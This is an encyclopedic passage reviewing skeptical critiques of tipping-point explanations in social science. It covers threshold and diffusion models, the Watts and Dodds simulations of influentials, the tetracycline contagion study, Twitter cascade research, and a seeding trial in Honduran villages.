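# Skeptical critiques of tipping-point explanations in social science

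## What a tipping-point explanation claims

In social science, a tipping point is a level past which change reinforces itself and carries a system to a different stable state, so that a small extra push has a large effect. A tipping-point explanation applies this idea to a past change, such as a halving of the crime rate or the fall within weeks of a government that looked secure. It attributes the whole change to a modest event, after which each person who changed made others more likely to change too. The usual rival explanation is that the large change had large causes, and that many people responded to them independently.

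### From neighbourhoods to climate policy

According to *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018), mathematicians and chemists were already describing abrupt changes of state in the 1880s. Social scientists came to the idea through race and housing in the United States. In 1957 the political scientist Morton Grodzins wrote of tipping in neighbourhoods that white families left as black families moved in. The economist Thomas Schelling built models of the process in the early 1970s, in which households differ in how mixed a neighbourhood they will accept. When the least tolerant household leaves, the mix changes for those who stay, the next household leaves, and the neighbourhood can pass quickly from one apparently steady make-up to another. Economists later looked for such jumps in census data. Schelling also applied the same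 reasoning to applause, jaywalking, bank runs and attendance at seminars, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, a survey of this family of models. Herbert Simon's 1954 work on elections is among the survey's earliest examples. If some voters like to back the winner, more than one forecast can be self-fulfilling, and a forecaster whom the public believes could in principle choose who wins.

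The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the idea its best-known general form in 1978, and the journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularised it in *The Tipping Point* (2000), which is about how fads and behaviours spread like epidemics. Milkoreit and colleagues found that the phrase "tipping point" began to spread through the scientific literature after 2000 and that its use rose steeply after 2004, though they leave open how much of this Gladwell caused. Climate scientists began using it in about 2005 for ice sheets and other parts of the climate that might change state abruptly.

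Work on climate policy then applied the term to society again. *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues, 2020) describes a growing body of work on "social tipping", the hope that a small intervention could set off rapid, self-amplifying change away from fossil fuels. Its example is the school-strike movement FridaysForFuture and its possible effect on European politics. Otto and colleagues (2020) proposed other candidates, including divestment from fossil-fuel companies, climate teaching in schools and emissions labels on products, which *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping* (Eker, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reviews. This work uses an explanation of past events to plan future ones, so it now matters much more whether the explanation was right.

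### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) illustrates the reasoning behind tipping-point explanations with 100 people in a square who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two rioters are enough to bring in the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined.

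If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else present will act on the example of just one person, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, yet the two crowds differ only by 1 in one person's threshold.

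The arithmetic is simple. Write F(x) for the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower, and r(t) for the share rioting at step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. This gives an exact meaning to feedback gain, which is how much further adoption one extra unit of adoption causes in the next round. In the original crowd every new rioter brings in exactly one more, so the gain is 1 all the way up. In the altered crowd it drops to zero at the very first step.

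The altered crowd also has a tipping point in the strict sense. Suppose a bystander with a threshold of 50 throws a stone by mistake. There are now two rioters, so the two people with threshold 2 join them, and the riot grows to 100. The crowd can settle at either one rioter or 100, and a single extra stone moves it from the first state to the second. A tipping-point explanation relies on this disproportion between cause and effect. The permanence of the change, however, follows from this simple version's assumption that nobody who has joined can leave.

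Granovetter also argued that outcomes can depend on heterogeneity, the spread of thresholds, preferences or circumstances across people. He gave the crowd bell-shaped thresholds with an average of 25, then widened the spread while keeping the average fixed. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. Chance can have a similar effect. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99, just over half of them end with one rioter or none.

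Granovetter's 1978 article contains no test of the model, so it is unclear how far its result applies to real crowds. The outcome's sensitivity to small changes in thresholds depends on people following them exactly. When Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a small chance of acting out of line with their threshold, most of the unpredictability disappeared. Thresholds are also very hard to observe. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, add that the bell-shaped threshold distributions modellers usually assume tend to lead to either nobody or everybody acting, which they regard as unrealistic. Granovetter's hypothetical crowd therefore shows that tipping is possible under stated assumptions, but it is not evidence that any particular riot, fashion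 or revolution tipped.

### The parts of the claim, and what each would look like in data

In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026), Abrams, Pereira and colleagues reduced tipping to self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. A tipping-point explanation of a particular event also needs a small trigger and an abrupt shift. Each of these five elements leaves a different kind of evidence.

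The trigger has to come before the change and be small by a standard not chosen after the fact. A reasonable standard is the range of shocks the same society had already absorbed without changing much.

Positive feedback means a change that produces more change in the same direction. Data should show that people become more likely to adopt a behaviour because others around them have adopted it, not because neighbours share incomes, schools and news. The feedback must also be strong enough that one unit of change, after going round the loop, produces at least one further unit, according to Abrams and colleagues. Their example is a microphone near a loudspeaker, which squeals only once the amplification passes a critical level. If each convert brings in half a convert on average, ten converts bring in five, those five bring in two or three, and the spread dies out at about twenty converts in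 total. Imitation this weak is real and worth measuring, but it does not produce a tipping point. Evidence that people copy one another is therefore much weaker support for a tipping point than writers on the subject often suppose.

A tipping-point explanation also claims that the whole system has a critical level. The literature also calls this level a threshold, which is confusing because Granovetter's thresholds apply to individuals. A small push should have a large effect near the critical level but a small effect well below it. If the response were proportional instead, doubling the push would roughly double the collective effect. Distinguishing the two patterns requires many cases with pushes of different sizes, or many places at different distances from the supposed level. One dramatic episode provides only a single point on the curve, which is consistent with either pattern.

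An abrupt shift is faster than the system's normal background rate of change. Abrams and colleagues allow social tipping to take anywhere from months to decades. Most things change over several decades, so an analyst who has not set the background rate in advance can find abruptness nearly anywhere.

Finally, the new state has to last after the push that caused it ends. Abrams and colleagues cite lakes that fertiliser run-off has turned murky. To clear the water, managers usually have to cut nutrients far below the level at which it became murky. A social equivalent would be a norm that survives the repeal of the law that created it. A craze that spreads quickly but fades within a year does not meet this condition.

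### Changes that only resemble tipping

Fast growth is the pattern most often mistaken for a tipping point. Something that grows at a steady 40 per cent a year doubles about every two years, but it seems to explode only when the numbers become large enough for people to notice, even though it has crossed no critical level. Abrams and colleagues do not count smartphones as a tipping point for a similar reason. Users attracted more users and then found it hard to go back, but adoption had no sharp threshold.

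An S-shaped adoption curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat, looks more persuasive, but a model published by the marketing scientist Frank Bass in 1969 produces one in a population of identical people. Each person who has not yet adopted does so at a rate that combines a constant part, for outside influences such as advertising, with an imitation part that grows with the share of people who already have the product. Suppose the constant part is 1 per cent a year and the imitation part is 40 per cent multiplied by the share of adopters. New adopters then arrive at 1 per cent of the population a year in the beginning, about 10 per cent a year near the halfway mark, and under 4 per cent a year once nine people in ten have adopted. Adoption takes off sharply, but a small push does not determine whether the product spreads. If the advertising effect doubles, half the population has adopted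 after a little over seven years instead of nine, and everyone adopts in the end either way.

Watts and Dodds (2009), in *Threshold Models of Social Influence*, contrast threshold models such as Granovetter's with Bass-type models. In a Bass-type model, each contact with an adopter has the same chance of converting someone. In a threshold model, one more contact has a large effect on a person just below their threshold and little effect otherwise. The two models can produce different adoption curves. Watts and Dodds cite work by the economist Peyton Young, in which a threshold model fitted the spread of hybrid corn in the United States better than a Bass-style model did. But showing this took a formal comparison of models, and even a threshold model need not tip. An S-curve can also arise without any influence between people. If a price falls steadily and the amounts people will pay follow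 a bell-shaped distribution, ownership rises in an S-curve. Abrams and colleagues are inconsistent about what counts as evidence of a threshold. They exclude smartphones for lacking a sharp threshold, yet the only evidence of one they list for electric cars is "S-curve".

A large common cause can also look like a tipping point. In a heatwave, thousands of people can go to the beach on the same day without copying anyone. A new law, a recession or a cheap new technology can likewise change behaviour across a whole country. A common cause is more likely if people with little contact with other adopters also change, places with more exposure to the cause change more, and behaviour drifts back when the cause goes away.

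### Complaints from inside the field

Some of the sharpest criticism of the term comes from researchers who use it. Milkoreit and colleagues analysed 71 papers from across the sciences and counted 23 features in the papers' definitions, with no clear pattern by discipline. None of the social-science papers actively used bifurcation theory, the mathematics behind the concept, and those that borrowed its vocabulary mostly used it as metaphor. It was often unclear whether the social systems had specific stable states to tip between. The reviewers proposed that a tipping point must at least involve multiple stable states, abrupt change, feedbacks that drive the change, and limited reversibility.

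Five years later, Eker and colleagues still found the term overused. They sorted 36 articles on social tipping and found that most of the discussion was theoretical or narrative, with little observational evidence. Authors also focused on feedbacks that would promote change and left out those that would resist it, such as polarisation and industry opposition. Eker and colleagues want to keep the idea and test it with data and simulation. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) are more critical, objecting in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the framing oversimplifies both natural and human systems.

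Abrams and colleagues reply that definitions vary because systems do, and that a critical level is rarely one number. For electric cars it depends on purchase price, charging points, battery range, petrol prices, policy and what the neighbours drive, so it moves as those conditions change. This is surely true, but if the level depends on six conditions, hardly anyone can say beforehand where it lies, and anyone whose prediction fails can always blame a change in one of them. Abrams and colleagues also rate threshold behaviour as weaker in social systems than in climate or ecological ones, and often gradual, because people can see a change coming and act on it. This is a large concession, because a small push will tend to have a small effect where the threshold is weak.

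Watts and Dodds question whether a cascade, a chain of adoptions in which each one can trigger others, needs unusually influential people to start it. Other critics suspect that people identify the trigger only after they know the outcome. Some point out that abrupt individual decisions can add up to smooth collective change when a population is varied. Political scientists have found that some publics push back against a policy as governments supply more of it. Sceptics also ask whether the critical levels and statistical signs of cascades that researchers report would look much different without any tipping.

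## The challenge to the influentials hypothesis

Writers who explain a social change by a tipping point often credit it to particular people, usually well connected, admired or persuasive. The influentials hypothesis is that a few such people can change a whole society because so many others follow their lead. An influential is someone who directly influences far more peers than average. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) tested the reasoning behind the hypothesis on simulated populations and found that influentials made only a modest difference under most of the conditions they tried.

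### From opinion leaders to connectors

In 1940, researchers from Columbia University studied how people in Erie County, Ohio, formed their opinions during the presidential election. *The Women Who Proposed Two-Step Flow* (Herrero, 2025) reports that a 1943 memorandum by Helen Schneider, a 23-year-old graduate student working on the data, contains the crucial finding that most people who gave reasons for changing their opinion said a relative, friend or colleague had convinced them. In 1944, Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues proposed that ideas often flow from radio and print to "opinion leaders", and from them to less active people, which became known as the two-step flow. The Columbia group then interviewed more than 700 women in Illinois about personal influence, and Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld set out the full theory in 1955. Two years later, Katz wrote in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*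 (1957) that further studies had largely corroborated the idea and considerably refined it.

The opinion leaders in this research were not famous, but they influenced the people around them because they were well informed, respected or knew a lot of people. Gladwell makes a bolder claim in *The Tipping Point*, writing that the success of any social epidemic depends heavily on "people with a particular and rare set of social gifts" (quoted in Wikipedia's *The Tipping Point*). One type is the connector, who knows many people and habitually introduces them to one another. Gladwell's (1999) *Six Degrees of Lois Weisberg* had profiled a Chicago grandmother who had met thousands of people. His historical example is Paul Revere. In ABC News' *You Know More People Than You Think*, he said that another rider also set out, but the townspeople responded to Revere because he was popular and knew so many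 of them. To find connectors, Gladwell hands people a list of surnames from the phone book and gives them a point for each one that belongs to somebody they know.

The surname test measures how many people somebody knows, but not whether knowing many people enables anyone to start a social epidemic. Watts and Dodds thought that researchers had mostly neglected this question. They cite a count of over 3,900 studies of opinion leaders and personal influence, which documented that some people influence their neighbours more than others do, but left unclear how, or even whether, this produces change across a society. Everett Rogers, the leading writer on the spread of innovations, had argued that adoption curves turn steep because opinion leaders adopt and tell others, but the curve in the Bass model turns steep without any opinion leaders.

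### One adopter among 10,000

Watts and Dodds simulated 10,000 people who each either keep an old behaviour or adopt a new one. The simulation randomly draws how many others each person influences, then picks those others at random. This number represents influence on the issue in question, so it reflects a person's expertise and standing as well as how many people they know. People who influence many others can also be influenced by many. In this basic version, the numbers stay fairly close to the average. When the average is three, the best-connected person influences about 12 others.

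Each person also has a threshold, the share of their own contacts who must adopt before they do. In Granovetter's riot model, by contrast, people respond to the whole crowd. The average threshold in the main runs was 0.18. At that threshold, a person with five contacts adopts once one of them has (20 per cent), while a person with six needs two, because one in six is only about 17 per cent.

The computer then makes one randomly chosen person adopt. If this exceeds any contacts' thresholds, they adopt too, then their contacts may follow, and so on until nobody else changes. Watts and Dodds repeated this many times, each time with a new population and a new network, and compared the average cascade started by an influential with the average cascade started by an ordinary person. They defined influentials as the 10 per cent of people with the most influence. Earlier researchers had set the cut-off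 anywhere from influencing three or four peers to influencing 14, or had included as much as the top 32 per cent. Watts and Dodds tried a wide range of cut-offs and found that their conclusions did not depend much on the choice.

### The cascade window

The size of the cascades depended much more on the network than on who went first. Watts (2002) had already explained why in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. Early in a cascade hardly anybody has more than one adopting contact, so the behaviour can spread only through easily influenced people, who will follow a single adopter. If everybody has a threshold of 0.18, these are the people with five contacts or fewer.

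In a very sparse network nearly everybody is easily influenced, but people are in small separate clusters, so a cascade cannot spread beyond the cluster where it began. In a very dense network chains of contacts link almost everybody, but most people have too many contacts for one adopter to influence them. Watts calls the range between the two the cascade window. Within it, a connected set of easily influenced people stretches across the whole network.

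The edges of the window follow from a condition that amounts to a feedback gain of 1. Take a link from a new adopter to somebody else. If that person is easily influenced and has k contacts, the behaviour can travel on along the other k − 1 links. Otherwise it stops there. Write z for the average number of contacts, p(k) for the share of people with k contacts and v(k) for the chance that a person with k contacts is easily influenced. People with many contacts sit at the end of many links, so a link leads to someone with k contacts with probability k·p(k)/z. On average, each link therefore opens up

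gain = Σ k(k − 1) · v(k) · p(k) / z

further links, and one person can set off a very large cascade only if this number is above 1. With every threshold at 0.18 and links placed at random, the formula gives these values:

| Average number of contacts | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

The window therefore runs from just over one contact per person to a little under six. Its limits shift slightly in finite networks, and in Watts's simulations with 1,000 people they were about 1.05 and 6.14. Watts and Dodds noted a small correction in 2009. Whitney had found that large cascades can also occur just above the upper limit, because triangles of contacts let two adopters together persuade a person whom neither could persuade alone.

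Inside the window, a cascade spreads beyond the easily influenced people. Once their cluster has adopted, more resistant people start to see several of their contacts adopt. Someone with eight contacts ignores the first adopter but joins after the second, when 25 per cent of their contacts have adopted. In Watts's simulations, the cascade then reached nearly everyone connected to the cluster by any chain of contacts, even when the cluster was a small part of the population.

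Near the upper edge, this produces long periods of calm. With an average of 6.14 contacts per person, one of 1,000 random starts set off a cascade that swept the whole network, and the others died out. Nothing would have distinguished that start beforehand. Watts and Dodds concluded that virtually anyone can start a large cascade, but only in a network that allows one.

### How much an influential adds

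In the 2007 simulations, influentials started larger cascades on average and set off large ones more often. When people averaged three contacts, however, influentials' cascades were barely larger than average, even though influentials directly reached about six people, twice as many as an average person. Since influentials are a tenth of the population, roughly nine in ten of the large cascades at that density would begin with somebody else.

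Watts and Dodds took proportionality as a reasonable test of whether influentials are important. They first divide the size of an influential's average cascade by the size of an average person's. They then divide the result by the ratio of the two people's direct reach:

relative multiplier = (influential's cascade ÷ average person's cascade) / (influential's contacts ÷ average person's contacts)

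A relative multiplier above 1 means that influentials have more effect than their extra contacts alone would explain. At three contacts per person, it was only a little over one half. In the basic model, it rose above 1 only in a narrow range of network densities near the upper end of the cascade window.

An approximation in Watts's 2002 paper helps to explain why extra contacts add so little. If the easily influenced cluster contains a share S of the population, a person with k contacts has a probability of about 1 − (1 − S)^k of being connected to it. When S is one half, three contacts give an 88 per cent chance of starting a large cascade and six give 98 per cent, so an influential has little advantage over an ordinary person. When S is only 1 per cent, the chances are 3.0 and 5.9 per cent, and doubling the contacts nearly doubles the chance. Extra contacts therefore help most near the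 edges of the window, where the cluster is small. Under this formula, the chance never rises more than in proportion to the number of contacts, so the formula must leave out whatever produces the strip near the dense edge.

Proportionality is a demanding test. A company that gives away free samples wants the largest cascade per sample, regardless of how many contacts each recipient has. By this looser standard, influentials clearly beat average people near both edges of the window but barely beat them in the middle. Watts and Dodds accept that a marginal advantage could be enough, depending on costs, but add that influentials are harder to find than average people and may be harder to enlist.

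Influentials could also matter by passing a behaviour on early, even if they did not start it. Watts and Dodds tested this by measuring how influential the adopters were at each step of cascades that reached more than 1,000 people. Early adopters were more influential than average in sparse networks, with 1.5 contacts per person, and less influential than average in dense ones, with 5.75. They were not as influential as the top 10 per cent in either case. Under a threshold rule, people with few contacts are easy to win over but cannot pass the behaviour to many others, while people with many contacts can pass it on widely but are harder to win over. A cascade therefore spreads through the best-connected of the easily influenced people. Watts and Dodds describe large changes of opinion in their model as "easily influenced people influencing other easily influenced people".

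### Changing the network and the rule

A weakness of the basic model is that nobody in it has an extraordinary number of contacts. Watts and Dodds therefore built networks with the same average of three contacts but a much wider spread, in which the best-connected person influenced 119 others instead of 12. They called such people hyperinfluentials and assumed, in these people's favour, that influence over each contact does not weaken as the number of contacts grows.

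The hypothesis did best in these networks. The relative multiplier now rose above 1 near both edges of the window, and over wider ranges. Exactly at the sparse edge, influentials set off cascades more than 10 times as large as average, although they directly reached only about six times as many people. However, cascades were smaller on average than in the basic networks, and even those started by influentials were less successful than those started by average people in the basic networks. The window was also slightly narrower. When a few people hold a large share of the contacts, easily influenced people have fewer contacts to pass the behaviour to. Watts and Dodds also knew of no empirical study in which anyone had directly influenced more than 100 others.

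In real social networks, unlike random ones, people's friends tend to know one another, so Watts and Dodds also modelled a population divided into groups, each linked to several others. In one version, people were as likely to know a given member of a neighbouring group as a given member of their own. In another, they knew at least as many people in their own group as in all the neighbouring groups combined. Both versions allowed cascades over a wider range of densities than random networks did, and both made influentials less important. The relative multiplier exceeded 1 only in the first version, within a narrow range of low densities. In the second, influentials at some densities set off smaller cascades than average people did. Watts and Dodds think this happens because influential people tend to belong to influential groups, so the people around them are also hard to influence.

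Another objection is that the threshold rule makes well-connected people hard to influence by construction. Watts and Dodds replaced it with the SIR (susceptible, infected, recovered) model from epidemiology, which treats every encounter alike, as the Bass model does. People with many contacts are then easier to influence, because they have more encounters. High density no longer prevented large cascades, and denser networks had larger and more frequent ones. Yet the relative multiplier stayed below 1 everywhere, even with hyperinfluentials, because average people now set off large cascades too. The one exception was that in sparse networks with hyperinfluentials, the first two rounds of adopters after the initiator were clearly influentials.

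### Where well-connected people could still matter

Watts and Dodds conclude that under "most conditions" influentials are only modestly more important than others. But these are conditions in a simulation, and nobody knows how often each occurs in real societies. In the middle of the cascade window (the range of conditions that allow large cascades), almost every initiator sets off a large cascade, yet most real products and causes never spread widely. Watts tried to explain why large cascades are rare in his 2002 paper. One explanation is that real networks are often near an edge of the window, where well-connected people have the greatest advantage. Another is that most new things are too unappealing to spread through any network, whoever starts them. The simulations cannot show which explanation is right.

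A more recent simulation suggests that winning over well-connected people matters a great deal. Cachero (2026), in *Compounding Vulnerability*, used networks of 2,000 members in which a few have very many contacts and the average is about four. With every threshold at 0.22, a cascade started at random reached an average of 0.28 per cent of the network. Cachero then made the best-connected tenth willing to follow a single adopter and changed nothing else, and the average rose to about 95 per cent. Before the change, these people had blocked cascades. Deleting them instead raised the average only to 18.7 per cent, because their links disappeared with them.

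This effect depends on fairly particular conditions. At a threshold of 0.10, where large cascades were already common, deleting the best-connected people cut the average cascade from 90 to about 43 per cent. At thresholds above about 0.25, cascades stayed tiny whether or not those people were deleted. Still, the result shows that the influentials hypothesis could be true if well-connected people are also unusually easy to persuade. Watts and Dodds consider that combination unlikely in practice, at least for hyperinfluentials, but they offer no measurements of it.

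Influentials might also be more persuasive with each contact, which is closer to Gladwell's idea of a social gift. In the 2007 model, influentials have more contacts, but each contact responds to them as to anyone else. *Influence of initiators on the tipping point in the extended Watts model* (2024) describes one way to relax this assumption by giving the initiators' contacts a different threshold from everyone else's.

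### Sparks and forests

Watts and Dodds compare a large cascade to a forest fire. Some fires grow many times larger than average because of wind, heat, low humidity and a large expanse of dry fuel, not because of the spark or the first tree that burned. As Dodds put it in Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced*, "If it had been raining, that same match wouldn't have had an effect." In a cascade, the cluster of easily influenced people corresponds to the dry fuel. On this view, the people at the beginning of a successful cascade may owe their position to timing and location, and only look special afterwards.

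In *The Hyping Point* (2008), a post on Seth's Blog, a marketing writer defended Gladwell, saying that people follow those around them like a herd and that nobody had ever claimed one influential person could change the herd. The first point doesn't count against the 2007 simulations, because the simulated people also copy those around them. The second is partly fair, because Gladwell wrote of social epidemics that are "driven by the efforts of a handful of exceptional people", while the simulations used a single initiator.

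In their 2009 chapter, Watts and Dodds tried larger starting groups but did not compare influentials with others. They started each cascade with ten people in a population of 10,000 divided into groups of ten, with every threshold at 0.15. A close-knit group of ten generally did better than ten people scattered at random. It could set off large cascades even when the average person had ten times as many contacts as the best-connected easily influenced person, because members of a group reinforce one another's adoption. They suggest that marketers might do better targeting close-knit groups than supposed influentials. This also qualifies their earlier account, since cascades in these networks can spread with few or no easily influenced people.

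Adweek's *Is the Tipping Point Real?* reports Gladwell's reply that academic articles can only uncover a little piece of the bigger picture. This is true of simulations in general, but it is not evidence that connectors do what he claims.

Watts and Dodds dispute that tipping depends on a special kind of person, not that it happens. Cascades in their own model tip, and do so dramatically near the dense edge of the window, where a slight difference in average contacts separates a network in which nothing spreads from one in which a single adopter can occasionally convert almost everybody. They also confine their argument to personal influence. The model leaves out the media through which Oprah Winfrey, newspaper columnists and popular bloggers reach people, so it provides little evidence about an AI system that answers millions of people directly.

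The assumptions restrict the result further. The model covers choices between two options that become more attractive as others adopt them, which excludes fashions that people drop once too many others follow. Its networks are guesses, because researchers had little data on who influences whom. There is also little evidence for the threshold rule, and some of it raises problems for the model. Watts and Dodds cite a laboratory experiment in which people tried to anticipate the majority choice in groups of 24 and behaved as if they had a threshold of one half. Under Watts's formula, if everyone has the same threshold and it is above one quarter, a random network has no cascade window at any density, so no single person could start a large cascade. The experiment may not reflect ordinary decisions, and thresholds that vary between people widen the window. But the model's results depend heavily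 on thresholds that nobody had measured outside the laboratory.

Watts and Dodds themselves call the influentials hypothesis an empirical question that simulation cannot resolve. They say they aimed to make its defenders specify who influences whom, and how, so that field studies could test the claim.

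## What field data show about influential people

The best-known field evidence that people pass new behaviour to one another comes from a study of doctors. In the mid-1950s, James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how 125 general practitioners in four small Illinois cities took up tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in November 1953. They used prescription records to date each doctor's first use, and asked doctors to name up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medical practice and up to three whose advice they sought. Their book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), presented the drug's spread as a social process, and for decades other researchers tested new theories of contagion on its data.

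### The missing salesmen

Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, concluded from the same data that contagion was not the main reason tetracycline spread. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, pointed out that earlier analyses had left out marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in its first year, placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and sent salesmen to visit doctors. When the original researchers asked adopters what had first influenced them, 57 per cent credited a salesman and 7 per cent a colleague. Colleagues mattered more at the end of the process, when 28 per cent of adopters named one as their final source of information and 5 per cent named a salesman.

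Van den Bulte and Lilien used data on 121 doctors over 17 months, 105 of whom adopted, to model the chance that a doctor who had not yet adopted would do so in a given month. Without marketing in the model, they reproduced the classic result that the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for doctors with the most exposure to colleagues who had adopted as for doctors with no exposure. They then added a running total of advertising pages in three medical journals, discounted by a quarter each month. The contagion effect became statistically insignificant in all four versions of the analysis. Their estimate for Lederle's advertising implies that the odds of adoption were about three and a half times as high when that advertising peaked as with no advertising.

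This result is weaker than it looks because exposure to colleagues and Lederle's advertising rose together over the period, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80. Data on only 121 doctors do little to separate their effects. The advertising measure is also the same for every doctor in a given month, so it cannot show whether doctors who saw more advertising adopted sooner. A later multilevel analysis of the same data again found that doctors' networks contributed to adoption. Still, Van den Bulte and Lilien showed that the most famous evidence for contagion is compatible with very little contagion.

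Once the analysis accounted for how many journals a doctor received, the number of colleagues who named that doctor as an adviser or discussion partner did not help to explain when the doctor adopted. Opinion leaders seem to have adopted early because they read more.

Later studies with better data did find contagion, including one that Van den Bulte himself co-wrote. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011), a study of doctors that also accounted for marketing, reports that the strength of contagion depended on how heavily earlier adopters used the product and on whether the doctors exposed to them considered themselves opinion leaders. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, also found contagion after controlling for individual salespeople and local market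 conditions, and estimated the social multiplier of marketing at about 11 per cent. If contagion adds 11 per cent to what marketing achieves directly, the total effect is 1.11 times the direct effect, which corresponds to a feedback gain of about 0.1. Contagion this weak is worth money to a drug company, but it is far below the gain of 1 that a runaway change requires.

### Predicting influence on Twitter

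Studies of influential people usually begin with cascades that succeeded, because the failures go unnoticed. *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) avoided this problem by following every shortened link of one common type on Twitter over two months in 2009, a total of 74 million cascades started by 1.6 million users. Watts, who wrote the 2007 simulation study with Dodds, was a co-author.

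The average cascade contained 1.14 people, including the person who started it. Most links were not reposted, while a few spread to thousands of people. The researchers then used data from the first month to predict each user's influence in the second. The only useful predictors were a user's number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's earlier links. Users who had more than about 1,870 followers and whose earlier links had averaged at least 6.2 reposts by direct followers set off about 8.7 further posts per link on average.

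When the researchers grouped similar users together, the predictions accounted for 98 per cent of the variation between the groups' averages, but for individual users they accounted for only 34 per cent. Users who started large cascades tended to have many followers and a good record, but most users with those advantages did not start large cascades. Paid workers also rated 795 links for interest and positive feeling. Links with higher ratings spread further on average, but adding the ratings did not improve the predictions.

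Bakshy and colleagues also estimated which users a marketer should pay to post links. They assumed a price of one cent per follower for each sponsored post, plus a fixed cost of finding and signing up each user. With no fixed cost, the least influential users, who had about 14 followers each, produced over 15 times as much influence per dollar as the most influential. Even when signing up each user cost $100, fairly ordinary users were the best value, and the most influential users became the best value only at about $1,000. These prices are hypothetical, and the links in the data, which users chose to post, may spread differently from paid ones. Reposting is also a narrow kind of influence and may have little to do with changing what people buy or how they vote.

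### How far things travel

A cascade that grows like an epidemic passes through many generations, and each person infects only a few others. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, looked for this pattern in seven online settings, from free retweets to a paid telephone service. The last column of the table gives the average number of people each adopter brought in, calculated from their results as 1 − 1/(mean cascade size). The formula holds because everyone in a cascade joined through someone else, except the person who started it, whom they called the seed.

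| Setting | Cascades with nobody but the seed | Mean cascade size | Adoptions within one step of a seed | New adopters per adopter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo! Kindness, a charity campaign | 89% | 1.2 | 99% | 0.2 |
| Zync, for watching videos together | 73% | 1.4 | 96% | 0.3 |
| The Secretary Game | 94% | 1.2 | 97% | 0.2 |
| News stories on Twitter | 95% | 1.2 | 98% | 0.2 |
| Videos on Twitter | 96% | 1.1 | 96% | 0.1 |
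| Friend Sense, a Facebook application | 84% | 1.4 | 94% | 0.3 |
| Yahoo! Voice, paid calls | 92% | 1.2 | 94% | 0.2 |

These averages are far below 1, and in four of the seven settings they are probably too high. In those four, the researchers inferred influence from the order in which connected people adopted, but friends with similar tastes often adopt the same thing independently. A low average could still be consistent with a few enormous epidemics, as it would be for influenza, where a handful of outbreaks may have caused most of the infections in history. Goel and colleagues checked for this and found that cascades of more than 10 people accounted for less than 10 per cent of adoptions in every setting. They acknowledge that true epidemics of sharing exist, citing an internet chain letter that passed through hundreds of generations.

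Their largest cascades came from Twitter and spread only a few steps. In two of the four largest, nearly all the adopters got the link directly from one user with a very large following. Finding out whether popular content typically spreads this way required many more large cascades and a way to measure their shape.

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed such a measure. They draw each cascade as a tree, with a link from each adopter to the person they got the content from, and calculate the average number of links separating any two adopters. For a cascade of n people,

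structural virality = (sum of the distances over all pairs of adopters) / (number of pairs).

In a pure broadcast, everybody gets the content from one source. The source is one link from each of the others, and the others are two links from one another, so the average distance between two people is 2 − 2/n, or 1.98 for 100 people. If 100 people instead pass something along in single file, the average is about 34. Counting generations would be simpler, but one long chain attached to a huge broadcast would make the whole cascade look viral. Average distance can also mislead, because two broadcasts joined by a long chain score highly even though nobody would call them viral.

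The study covered about a billion cascades of news stories, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. Only about one in 4,000 reached 100 people. The researchers measured the structural virality of these 219,855 cascades, which ranged from pure broadcasts to long branching chains. Pictures and videos typically scored below 3, even in cascades of 10,000 or more. Petitions typically scored between 7 and 8, which is comparable to a branching tree three or four generations deep. News stories scored about 3 in small cascades and rose towards 8 in the largest. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news and almost zero for the other types of content, so more popular items had generally not spread more virally. In a sample, the most and least viral cascades also had nearly identical adoption curves, so a curve of total adoptions over time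 is little evidence of whether people influenced one another.

Goel and colleagues conclude that the popular idea of a tipping point is largely irrelevant to events like these. In their best-fitting simulation, each adopter passed the content to about 0.5 other people on average, and large cascades happened when an item reached somebody with an enormous following. Well-connected people therefore matter more than in the basic Watts and Dodds model, but as broadcasters. Similarly, Centola (2019) reports in *Influential Networks* that accounts with over 100,000 followers strongly influenced those followers, but news stories seldom travelled far beyond them because further spread depended on people with less influence.

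### Choosing whom to start with

In a seeding trial, researchers choose who gets a product or a lesson first and then measure how far it spreads, so they can compare well-connected people with others directly. In 2015, Kim and colleagues reported a trial that promoted multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water in 32 Honduran villages with 5,773 people. In some villages they started with the 5 per cent of people whom the most others named as family or friends, in others with randomly chosen people, and in a third group with friends of randomly chosen people. The third method relies on the friendship paradox, in which a random person's friend tends to be better connected than that person because people with many friends appear on many friends' lists.

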